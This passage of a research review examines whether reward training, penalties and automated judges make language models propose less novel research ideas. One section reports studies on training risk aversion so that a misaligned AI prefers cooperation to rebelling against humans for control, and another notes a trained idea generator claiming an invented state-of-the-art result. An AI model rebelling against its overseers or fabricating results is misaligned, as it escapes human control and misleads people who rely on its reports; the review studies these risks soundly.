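The average score for post-training ideas rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and the average for pretraining ideas rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Even after training, the average post-training idea scored well below the original program, partly because failed runs counted as 0.

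The ideas also became much more alike. In the first round of pretraining, 51 of the 128 ideas involved one of two simple changes. They either replaced a standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals with a different one or averaged the network's weights over several points in training. By round 68, 119 of the 128 ideas involved one of these changes.

The model's reasoning became shorter as well. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning produced more complicated ideas, which were more likely to fail. Training would then have favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

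Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. Adding earlier ideas to the prompt made no significant difference in the early rounds. A bonus for length kept the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. A penalty for repeating the previous round's ideas kept new ideas varied, but the scores were not markedly better. They stopped all three trials early, so the results are preliminary.

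### Searching without training

The same system found much better ideas through evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged. After a first batch of new ideas, Si and colleagues split each round into two parts. In one part, they showed the model earlier ideas that had beaten the original program and asked for variants that combined their strengths. In the other, they showed it a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The two parts started out equal in size, and the share given to variants then grew.

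| Task | Original program | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: minutes to reach a target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human results came from students in a Stanford course and from a public leaderboard for fast pretraining. Search also beat repeated sampling without feedback. When GPT-5 proposed pretraining ideas in batches of 80, the two methods did about equally well in the first batch, but search was well ahead from the second batch on.

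The winning post-training idea was fairly modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler algorithm without clipping worked better here than standard GRPO, then tuned that algorithm's settings. This reached 69.4% in the second round after the initial batch. Sonnet's best idea that involved more than changing settings reached 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds, but Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

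These results don't prove that search is better than reinforcement learning. The search used Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the Qwen model that Si and colleagues trained. A fair comparison would use the same model for both methods.

### Why the best idea did not improve

A reward of 0 for failure can be a severe penalty when successful ideas all earn similar scores well above 0. On the pretraining task, a harmless change that performs as well as the original program earns 0.307. The best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141, which would earn 0.318. A model that tries for that idea instead of a harmless change can gain only 0.011 but risks losing 0.307.

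Because GRPO compares ideas within a group, those rewards work like 1 point for the best idea, 0 for a harmless change and about −27 for a failure. The ambitious idea earns more on average only if it runs successfully at least 96% as often as the harmless one. In post-training, the best idea would earn 0.694 and a harmless change 0.480, so the ambitious idea would need to run only about 69% as often.

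Training on average reward therefore favoured safe ideas here, unlike in mathematics, where all right answers earn the same. But the scoring made this much worse. If each idea had earned only its improvement over the original program, with a minimum of 0, failures and harmless changes would have earned the same, and only real improvements would have earned more, even with average-reward training.

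The rise in the average may also be weak evidence that the ideas improved. If every pretraining idea that ran had only matched the original program, an increase in the share that ran from 63% to 80% would have raised the average from 0.194 to 0.246. The model could have raised that share by proposing ideas that were easier to code.

Weak execution probably added to the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas ran successfully 84% of the time when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% when GPT-5 did. Failures usually involved complicated changes or software that the system didn't support. Some good ideas may have received a reward of 0 because the coding model couldn't implement them. A better coding model would raise the expected reward for bold ideas without any change to the training objective.

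Training on a single prompt may help explain why the collapse was so severe. The model could score well by learning one reliable response, and no other tasks required a wider range. But training on thousands of mathematics problems can also narrow a model, so the single prompt is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The choice of model may have mattered too. Two simple changes already made up 40% of Qwen's pretraining ideas in the first round, so training had little variety to reinforce. The TTT-Discover system improved its best results by training on single problems, but it used a larger model, an archive of earlier solutions and an objective that favours the highest scores.

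None of Si and colleagues' three remedies changed the score of 0 for failed runs. A useful next test would be to exclude failed ideas from the update. If the model then kept proposing a wider range of ideas, the zeros probably caused the collapse. If it still settled on the same two changes, the cause would more likely be the single prompt, the model's limited variety or the repeated reinforcement of common successes.

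## Do the judges of research ideas reward novelty?

When an experiment takes minutes, a developer can test an idea by running it. Most research ideas take longer to test, so a judge has to decide from a written proposal whether the idea deserves a reward. A developer who offers a large reward for bold successes therefore depends on the judge to recognise them. If the judge prefers familiar ideas, training will make a model more conventional even without a penalty for failure.

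### What scientists would pursue

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, wrote to the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, a model extracted the puzzle, its background and the scientists' own hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and its background, and asked them to propose hypotheses. Each participant rated five hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue, on scales from 1 to 9. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

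Probability had the largest influence on whether a scientist wanted to pursue a hypothesis, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Novelty therefore counted in a hypothesis's favour, but only a little. For example, a bold hypothesis that scored 8 for novelty, 3 for probability and 5 for feasibility would have a weighted total of 2.54, while a familiar one that scored 4, 6 and 7 would have 3.25. Novelty's coefficient would have to be about two and a half times as large for the bold hypothesis to rank higher.

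Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse, most of all in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. The ratings don't quite establish this. A scientist who simply multiplied the chance of success by the value of success would also prefer the more probable of two equally valuable ideas. The survey did not ask how much each hypothesis would matter if it were true, and a novel hypothesis can be trivial. (In the NIH data, too, reviewers favoured novel grants while marking down risky ones.)

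The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue them, even after the researchers accounted for how novel, feasible and probable the scientists rated them. Some of this reluctance may therefore be about the AI source, or the time and equipment available, rather than the ideas themselves.

### Reasoning models had more varied ideas

Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from the seven reasoning models were about as varied as those of the human authors, while hypotheses from the 19 non-reasoning models clustered together. Model size alone did not explain the difference. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually train them heavily with verifiable rewards, so the finding suggests that training on rewards does not always narrow a model's ideas.

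This result doesn't contradict the mathematics experiments, which compared many attempts by one model before and after training. Bao and colleagues mostly compared hypotheses from different models, and each model proposed only as many as the paper contained. Seven models could each favour one kind of idea and still differ from one another. The non-reasoning models had also been through post-training, so the study did not compare models trained with and without rewards.

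Still, heavy reward training evidently doesn't always leave a group of models with similar ideas. Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider several perspectives before it answers. If so, training that shortens the reasoning, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, may reduce variety more than reward training in general does.

The models did avoid null hypotheses, which here means predictions that an expected effect is absent. The human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

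Base models, which have had only pretraining, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained models, so post-training is not the obvious cause. Scientists rarely publish null results, so the training text contains few examples.

### Judges that approve of almost everything

A developer could save the scientists' time by asking another language model to judge the ideas. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rubric the scientists used. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The models put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

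The automated judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human ones. The scientists' ratings did not support such a gap.

Stricter instructions make a judge reject more weak ideas, but also more good ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and passed all of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

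This judge would be almost useless for training with the standard prompt, because it would give every idea in most groups the same verdict, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group. The aggressive prompt would create differences, but many would come from mistaken verdicts.

### What a reward model would learn from the ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model, based on Qwen3-14B, to predict the scientists' ratings. It gives each hypothesis a score s. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chance of a scientist rating hypothesis A above hypothesis B is

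1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

An extra term pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. In 69% of new pairs of biology hypotheses, the model identified the one the scientist had rated more novel. Independent conference reviewers agreed with each other on 61% of pairs, although they were comparing whole papers rather than hypotheses.

Bao and colleagues did not train an idea generator on these scores. The effect of doing so would depend on which rating the developer rewarded. A reward model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible of two hypotheses 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so rewarding its scores would probably produce ideas that were more original but harder to test. Rewarding willingness to pursue would instead favour the familiar hypothesis in the example above.

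Bao and colleagues suggest that research can narrow even when models offer varied ideas, because scientists choose the safest ones. Training a generator on those choices would teach it to make the same selection, so scientists would rarely see the ideas they might have rejected. Scientists also rated the hypotheses before anyone tested them, so a generator trained on the ratings would learn what scientists find promising, which may not turn out to be true.

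### Training models to write ideas that get cited

Citations offer a reward that does not depend on anybody's first impression. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It has three stages:

1. Collect 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper has significantly more citations than the other.
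2. Train a judge on these pairs. It sees the titles and abstracts and earns 1 point for picking the more cited paper.
3. Train an idea generator that reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up studies. The judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The best judge, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, picked the more cited paper in a pair 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 81.6% of the time. The trained judge was equally accurate on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and training still helped when both papers were by the same academic.

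Three language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. The larger generator's ideas won the majority vote 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues trained a generator using a judge that had never learned from citations, its ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over 50% came without any training on citations.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, scored each idea separately. They took about 100,000 computer science papers and extracted each one's research goal and main idea, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five bins by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. They then trained a reward model based on Qwen3-8B to predict the bin from the goal and the idea. It predicted the right bin 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for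 GPT-5, and was within one bin 90.6% of the time.

The generator, also based on Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate the ideas in published papers. It then trained with a version of GRPO, earning 0 to 5 points depending on the bin the reward model predicted. Kale and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge whether each new idea was impactful compared with a published idea with the same goal. The table shows how often each evaluator judged the new idea impactful.

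| Evaluator | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the ideas written after reinforcement learning, but they disagreed greatly about how many were impactful. Kale's group and Tong's both used language models to evaluate the ideas and didn't carry out any of them. Such judges matched scientists poorly in Bao and colleagues' study, so the gains may partly reflect more persuasive writing.

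Kale and colleagues describe the new ideas as more concrete, with clearer components and engineering details. The description of one example, a system for detecting faked faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody had built the system. A single example can't show how often this happens, but a reward for predicted impact has no term that penalises an invented result.

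### Do citations reward boldness or fashion?

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) argues that citations measure visibility, prestige and professional networks more than quality. Kale and colleagues also acknowledge that citations can reflect popularity and dominant research paradigms. Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge was also right 86.3% of the time when predicting which of two papers had received more attention online. It may have learned to recognise good research, popular topics or both.

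A fashionable paper can still be bold, and a paper that opens up a new field may collect thousands of citations. But both training methods discard most of the advantage of such a high count. For example, a bold idea with a 10% chance of 1,000 citations and a 90% chance of none averages 100, five times as many as a safe idea that reliably gets 20. Yet the safe idea gets more citations in nine comparisons out of ten, so a judge rewarded for picking the winner should choose it.

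A bold idea like this wins under pairwise judging only if its chance of success is above one half, however large the prize. The threshold would be the same if a wrong answer carried a penalty as large as the prize and the alternative were worth nothing. Tong and colleagues' method could therefore make a model as cautious as such a penalty would, even though it never explicitly penalises failure.

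The five bins keep only slightly more information about the size of a success. An idea predicted to land in the top bin scores 5 points and one predicted to land in the middle bin scores 2.5, so an idea expected to get 400 citations a year scores only twice as much as one expected to get 10. Because the reward depends on one predicted bin, a long shot whose most likely outcome is to be ignored should score nothing.

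Both datasets consist of published papers, so they omit most of the bold ideas that failed before publication. A reward model trained on them could overestimate how often bold ideas succeed, which would at least partly counteract any bias against such ideas. Neither study measured whether its trained generator took more risks, so it is unclear which bias is stronger.

Trehan and Chopra tried to measure research taste without relying on citations. They showed eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project, along with two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Across 80 pairs, the models chose the authors' option both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases, where random choice would give 25%. When they chose the other option both times, they often preferred scaling up or generalising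 the existing work to developing a new method or an application. That could be a preference for safe extensions, but Trehan and Chopra did not check how often each kind of choice was available.

### How well experts agree with one another

A judge can only learn expert taste if experts share some of it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' preferences initially agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% among the preferences they then held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

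For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which human agreement was an estimated 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs. Most models were close to the 50% expected by chance.

Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

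TASTE measures the overall quality of proposals, not their novelty. Its filters also favour proposals whose merits experts can agree on, and experts may disagree about bold ones. A model could therefore do well on this test and still miss the unusual ideas that a developer most wants to reward.

Rewarding the average of several experts' scores would create a similar problem. A proposal that all five experts rate 3 out of 5 would beat one that a single expert rates 5 and the other four rate 2, even if the enthusiastic expert has noticed something the others missed.

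### Novelty before and after the work is done

Even a judge who likes novelty may reward ideas that fail when tried. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's ideas to be more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, reviewers gave higher ratings to the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas. The survey cautions that these tests used models from 2024 and 2025.

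*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI models only literature from before 2026, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers published that year in four areas of computer science. The models were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers.

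That could mean that the unusual ideas were bad, as *IdeaTaste* suggests, or that experts undervalue unfamiliar ones, as Bao and colleagues' results might suggest. Carrying out a sample of the proposals would help distinguish the two. In either case, rewarding a model for similarity to the human papers would discourage it from proposing anything the field was not already going to do.

In political science, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, models did fairly well at matching the questions a field is about to study, but that is an easier test than finding better ones.

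### The measure behind the 936 agents

In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reported on *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Most of the studies were about small open language models. People operated the laboratories, as Torres (2026) explains in *No. 036*, and gave the agents hardware, budgets and topics.

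*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) compares the agents' work with human research in two ways. In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing who had written them. The agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Automated judges in Bao and colleagues' study overrated the novelty of model-written hypotheses. If the Gemini models did the same, the true novelty gap would be wider than 0.39.

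The difference was much larger in the other comparison, which covered continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

| Share of papers that | Agents (125 studies) | Humans (166 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

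The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for new contributions, but the agents' studies had not been selected this way, so the table exaggerates the difference between typical human and agent work. The table still fits Maier's description of the agents, which usually diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and then stopped without proposing a solution.

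When negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited each other's negative results just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit may have encouraged honest reporting, but it did not lead to many new methods. In separate controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

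## Does caution learned on one kind of task spread to another?

Developers can most easily penalise errors on questions with known answers, such as trivia, medical exams and mathematics. If a model learns to hold back only on such questions, its research ideas should be as bold as before, but if it learns to avoid possible mistakes in general, its ideas may become less bold even though no grader ever penalised one. Most of the evidence is about whether caution spreads between more similar tasks, from one quiz to another or from small bets to large ones.

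### From one quiz to another

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on MedMCQA and then tested them on a second dataset, MedQA. Models trained with heavier penalties again gave fewer wrong answers but abstained more often. The two tasks are similar, though, since both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

Terven and colleagues tried a larger one, training on TriviaQA and also testing on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The table gives averages over answer thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

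| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answering | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Four versions trained with reinforcement learning | 28–46% | 22–31% | 10–23% | 49–59% |
| Separate selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

The caution clearly carried over to NQ-Open, where the trained models declined most of the questions. But about half of the answers they did give were wrong. Answering raises the score only if fewer than 35% or 15% of the answers are wrong, depending on the threshold, so every system scored below the zero it would have gotten by never answering. The selector came closest to zero, losing 0.012 points per question.

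The selector still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time on NQ-Open, compared with 85% on TriviaQA. But its confidence scores, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated only on TriviaQA, were too high. At a threshold of 65%, only 54% of the answers it released were right, and at 85%, only 66% were. Strict grading also made the selector look worse than it was. Correcting some of the grades by hand reduced the loss to 0.004 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

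In this experiment, reluctance to answer carried over better than the ability to tell when an answer was good enough. That combination would be harmful in research because a model would hold back good unusual ideas along with bad ones.

### Stating the penalty during training

The spread of caution would matter less if developers could turn it off. A model that adjusted its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt could be strict about drug doses and relaxed when brainstorming. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model, but it responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

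They trace this to the training objective. If the model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is

P(right) − E[λ] × P(wrong),

where E[λ] is the average penalty, 3.6 in this case. That is the same reward as under a constant penalty of 3.6. Training can improve on it only if the model begins to behave differently at different penalties and earns more by doing so.

The scores of the separately trained models suggest that a model would gain little by adjusting to the prompt. Using the matching model for each of the five penalties would average 0.68 points per problem, while using the λ = 2 model for all of them would average 0.65, a difference of only about 0.03. The model trained with λ at 0 solved almost 90% of these problems, so the penalty probably didn't change the best response on most of them. Harder problems might reward a model more for adjusting to the prompt.

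Terven and colleagues found a similarly weak response. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 points when the training reward had followed the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points when it had not.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a single model that adjusts its caution to a requested level of risk, including levels it wasn't trained on. The method builds on attempts to prevent rare harmful outputs, so it may not work as well for abstention.

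### From small bets to astronomical ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution spreads between tasks that differ much more, though they used bets instead of questions. They wanted to know whether risk aversion could limit the damage from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

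Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes the safety case. Suppose that a misaligned AI believes a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of giving it control of the universe. If it values every extra dollar equally, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. A much smaller offer would be enough if extra resources quickly lost their value for the AI. The report illustrates this with the utility function

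u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However large the prize, its utility never exceeds 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than that.

The argument fails once an AI is almost certain it would win. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger but less certain payment.

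Developers cannot safely offer an AI real gambles for enormous stakes, so they would have to train it on small ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option, a good chance of a moderate prize, stood for cooperation, and the risky option, a smaller chance of a vast prize, stood for rebellion.

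| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Imitating 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, but with 300 questions on which the best options tie | about 70% |
| Learning from 600 pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other small models. They consider the results too inconsistent to rely on as a safeguard, since even the best methods failed to produce the safe choice about 30% of the time.

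Some of the learned caution depended on the question's format. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced the menu of options with a budget that the model could divide as it liked. Models trained by imitation or from pairs of answers often put the whole budget on the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models to behave like a character described in writing as risk-averse, using open-ended situations without menus of numerical odds. When they changed the test format in four ways, the best version of each of two Qwen models made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. But on two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better.

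Training a general character can also make a model too cautious. One Gemma model turned down every gamble in a test where the intended preferences narrowly favoured gambling. Dhoot and colleagues had tried to prevent this, and one of their descriptions includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid".

The models' ordinary abilities hardly changed after training. A conference abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports no significant loss on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions. In Dhoot and colleagues' study, average scores on the same test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models', and scores on graduate-level science questions rose for three of the four models. The clearest side effect, seen in all four, was a stronger stated preference for immediate rewards. None of these tests required a model to propose new ideas.

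### Risking money and voicing an idea

Aversion to risking resources is different from reluctance to voice an uncertain idea. A model loses no resources from a failed idea unless someone ties a payment or penalty to it, and even then the amount matters.

Suppose an AI can earn a sure 30 cents for a safe idea or try a bold one with a one-in-ten chance of success. A risk-neutral AI would choose the bold idea if success paid more than $3. A risk-averse AI with the utility function above would need only slightly more, $3.04. But if the safe idea paid $30, no prize would be large enough for the risk-averse AI to choose the bold one, because it would value a one-in-ten chance of unlimited wealth at only $10.54. The same preferences can make a model bold when little of its own money is at stake and extremely cautious when a lot is.

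Forethought compares a risk-averse AI to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings but takes larger risks with the fund's money because the pay scheme rewards it. Developers could similarly pay the AI in a way that encourages long shots. This would require recognising good research, which Forethought accepts is difficult in AI safety. One of its suggestions is to promise payment once people can evaluate the work.

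Experiments also suggest that the two kinds of caution don't always occur together. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) compared decisions about answering questions with pure gambles that had the same payoffs. Models generally chose more rationally in the pure gambles, where they didn't have to answer a question or judge their own confidence. In Dhoot and colleagues' Gemma models, risk aversion learned from decisions about the AI's own resources carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to another person's money.

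Qwen3-8B may also be a poor guide to the strongest models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% when the gamble was worth $10 on average and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at every gamble size. Training that makes Qwen3-8B cautious might have a different effect on a model that already becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

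Training could produce both kinds of caution even if they are distinct. Forethought warns that risk-aversion training might bring out a broader "timid" or unambitious character, because such characters in the pretraining text tend to avoid risks. A model that learned to play such a character might make safer bets and propose duller experiments.

### Factual accuracy and creativity

Two studies looked at both creativity and interventions that affect factual accuracy, but neither trained models with error penalties. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for parts of two small models that mattered for writing stories. They replaced each part's output with its average and measured how much the stories' creativity scores fell. They then made the same replacements in the ten most important parts while the models answered factual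 questions. Several of these replacements improved accuracy clearly more than replacing randomly chosen parts did.

If creativity and factual errors share some of the same mechanisms, training against errors could also reduce creativity. But one of the creativity measures was how much the meaning changed between consecutive sentences of a very short story, which is very different from the novelty of a research idea. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more caution, since a model can get more answers right without declining more questions.

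*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of reducing hallucination that require no further training. It measured how varied the models' stories were and how often their programs used techniques not found in human solutions.

- Having the model question and revise its first draft usually increased these measures, by as much as 12.5% for one small model on programming.
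- Contrasting the predictions of the model's earlier and later layers usually reduced them slightly, by up to 8% on stories.
- Looking up relevant documents, which they tested only on programming, made little consistent difference.

The effect of reducing hallucinations on creativity depends on the method, and checking a draft may even help a model find alternatives. But the measures of creativity are crude. The story measure counts varied wording, and the programming measure gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program fails.

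### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models with different error penalties and then measured the novelty of their research ideas. A research group could do this with an open model:

1. Make several copies of one model and train them on the same factual questions, with λ at 0, 1 and 5. Let every copy abstain, since the penalty may otherwise cancel out, and repeat each training run at least three times.
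2. Check on new questions that the copies differ in how often they abstain. Introduce the heavier penalties gradually so that no copy stops answering altogether.
3. Ask every copy, and the model from before this training, for 20 ideas on each of many research problems. Record refusals and expressions of doubt, then rewrite the ideas in one standard style without them, so that raters cannot recognise a cautious model by its wording.
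4. Have scientists rate the ideas without knowing which model wrote them. They should score novelty, the chance of success and the value of success separately, because their willingness to pursue an idea depends more on how probable it seems than on its novelty.
5. Compare both the average idea and the best of each 20, and test a sample of the ideas in a field where experiments are cheap.

Comparing only the averages could miss an important loss. Suppose two models' ideas both average 5 out of 9, but the standard deviation is 1 for one model and 1.5 for the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 ideas would average about 6.9 for the first model and 7.8 for the second. A second group of scientists should rate the winning ideas again, because the highest of 20 ratings is partly due to luck.

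If novelty scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment would need about 700 independently rated ideas from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between them. Comparing the models' ideas on the same problems could reduce that number.

Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Novelty falls as λ rises | Caution spreads from questions to ideas |
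| Novelty falls equally at every λ, including 0 | Training on factual questions narrows the ideas, whatever the penalty |
| Novelty stays the same, but expressions of doubt become more common | The penalty changes how the model presents its ideas |
| Average novelty stays the same, but the best ideas become less novel | The penalty removes the most unusual ideas |

Developers could train another set of copies with Damani and colleagues' reward for honest confidence instead of a fixed penalty. If those copies made as few confident errors as the penalised ones but proposed more novel ideas, that would be direct evidence that developers can train a model for honesty without making it reluctant to propose new ideas.

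## How much boldness is affordable when proposals can be checked?

A wrong idea does little harm if somebody discards it before anyone acts on it. A developer could therefore let a model propose ideas freely and use a test, a proof verifier or an experiment to keep only the ones that work. Whether this succeeds depends on how often wrong ideas pass the check and how much time and money each check takes.

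### When most approved ideas are wrong

Suppose one proposal in 100 is right, and a checker passes every right proposal and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, it passes the right one and about five of the 99 wrong ones. So only about 17% of the proposals it passes are right, even though its verdicts are correct 95% of the time.

If a share p of the proposals is right and the checker passes a share F of the wrong ones, the share of approved proposals that are right is

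p / (p + (1 − p)F).

| Chance that a proposal is right | Right among approved, F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A model that proposes ideas less likely to succeed therefore needs a stricter checker. If the chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of bad ideas the checker approves has to fall about tenfold to keep the approved ideas equally reliable.

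A second checker with the same 5% error rate would raise the share of right ideas from 17% to 80%, provided that the two made their mistakes independently. When language models are used as judges, their mistakes are often correlated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a finding that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

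Even a 17% success rate can be worth having if a better check follows. Suppose a program can screen an idea for $1 and an experiment can settle it for $1,000. Running the experiment on every idea costs $100,000 per working idea. Screening first leaves about six experiments per working idea and cuts the cost to about $6,050. If the program also rejected half of the right ideas, the cost would still be only about $11,100.

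### The price of a long shot

The formula for the answer threshold can include the checker. Let a right idea be worth V points, let a wrong idea cost λ points if it gets through, and let each check cost c. A proposal is worth making when

p > (Fλ + c) / (V + Fλ).

Without a checker, F is 1 and c is 0, so the threshold is the usual λ/(1 + λ) when V is 1. A checker reduces the penalty from λ to Fλ but subtracts c for every proposal, right or wrong. The table uses V = 1 and λ = 1.

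| Checker | Lowest chance of success worth proposing |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Passes 5% of wrong ideas, free | 4.8% |
| Passes 5%, costs 0.01 per check | 5.7% |
| Passes 5%, costs 0.1 per check | 14% |
| Passes 5%, costs 0.5 per check | 52% |
| Never wrong, costs 0.1 per check | 10% |

A checker that uses few resources makes ideas with a 5% chance of success worth proposing, but one that uses many can leave the developer no bolder than before. If using a flawless checker takes resources worth a tenth of a success, the chance of success an idea needs to be worth proposing falls from 50% to 10%, which still rules out an idea with a 1% chance.

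This also affects how a developer should train the model. If a checker that is easy to run will stop 95% of the failures, training with the full penalty of 1 teaches the model to propose only ideas with at least a 50% chance of success, when about 5% would be enough. When λ was 1, an idea with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success had to be worth 129 points to beat a safe idea worth a sure 0.3. With this checker, it has to be worth only about 35, as long as both ideas go through the same check.

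### Mathematics as the favourable case

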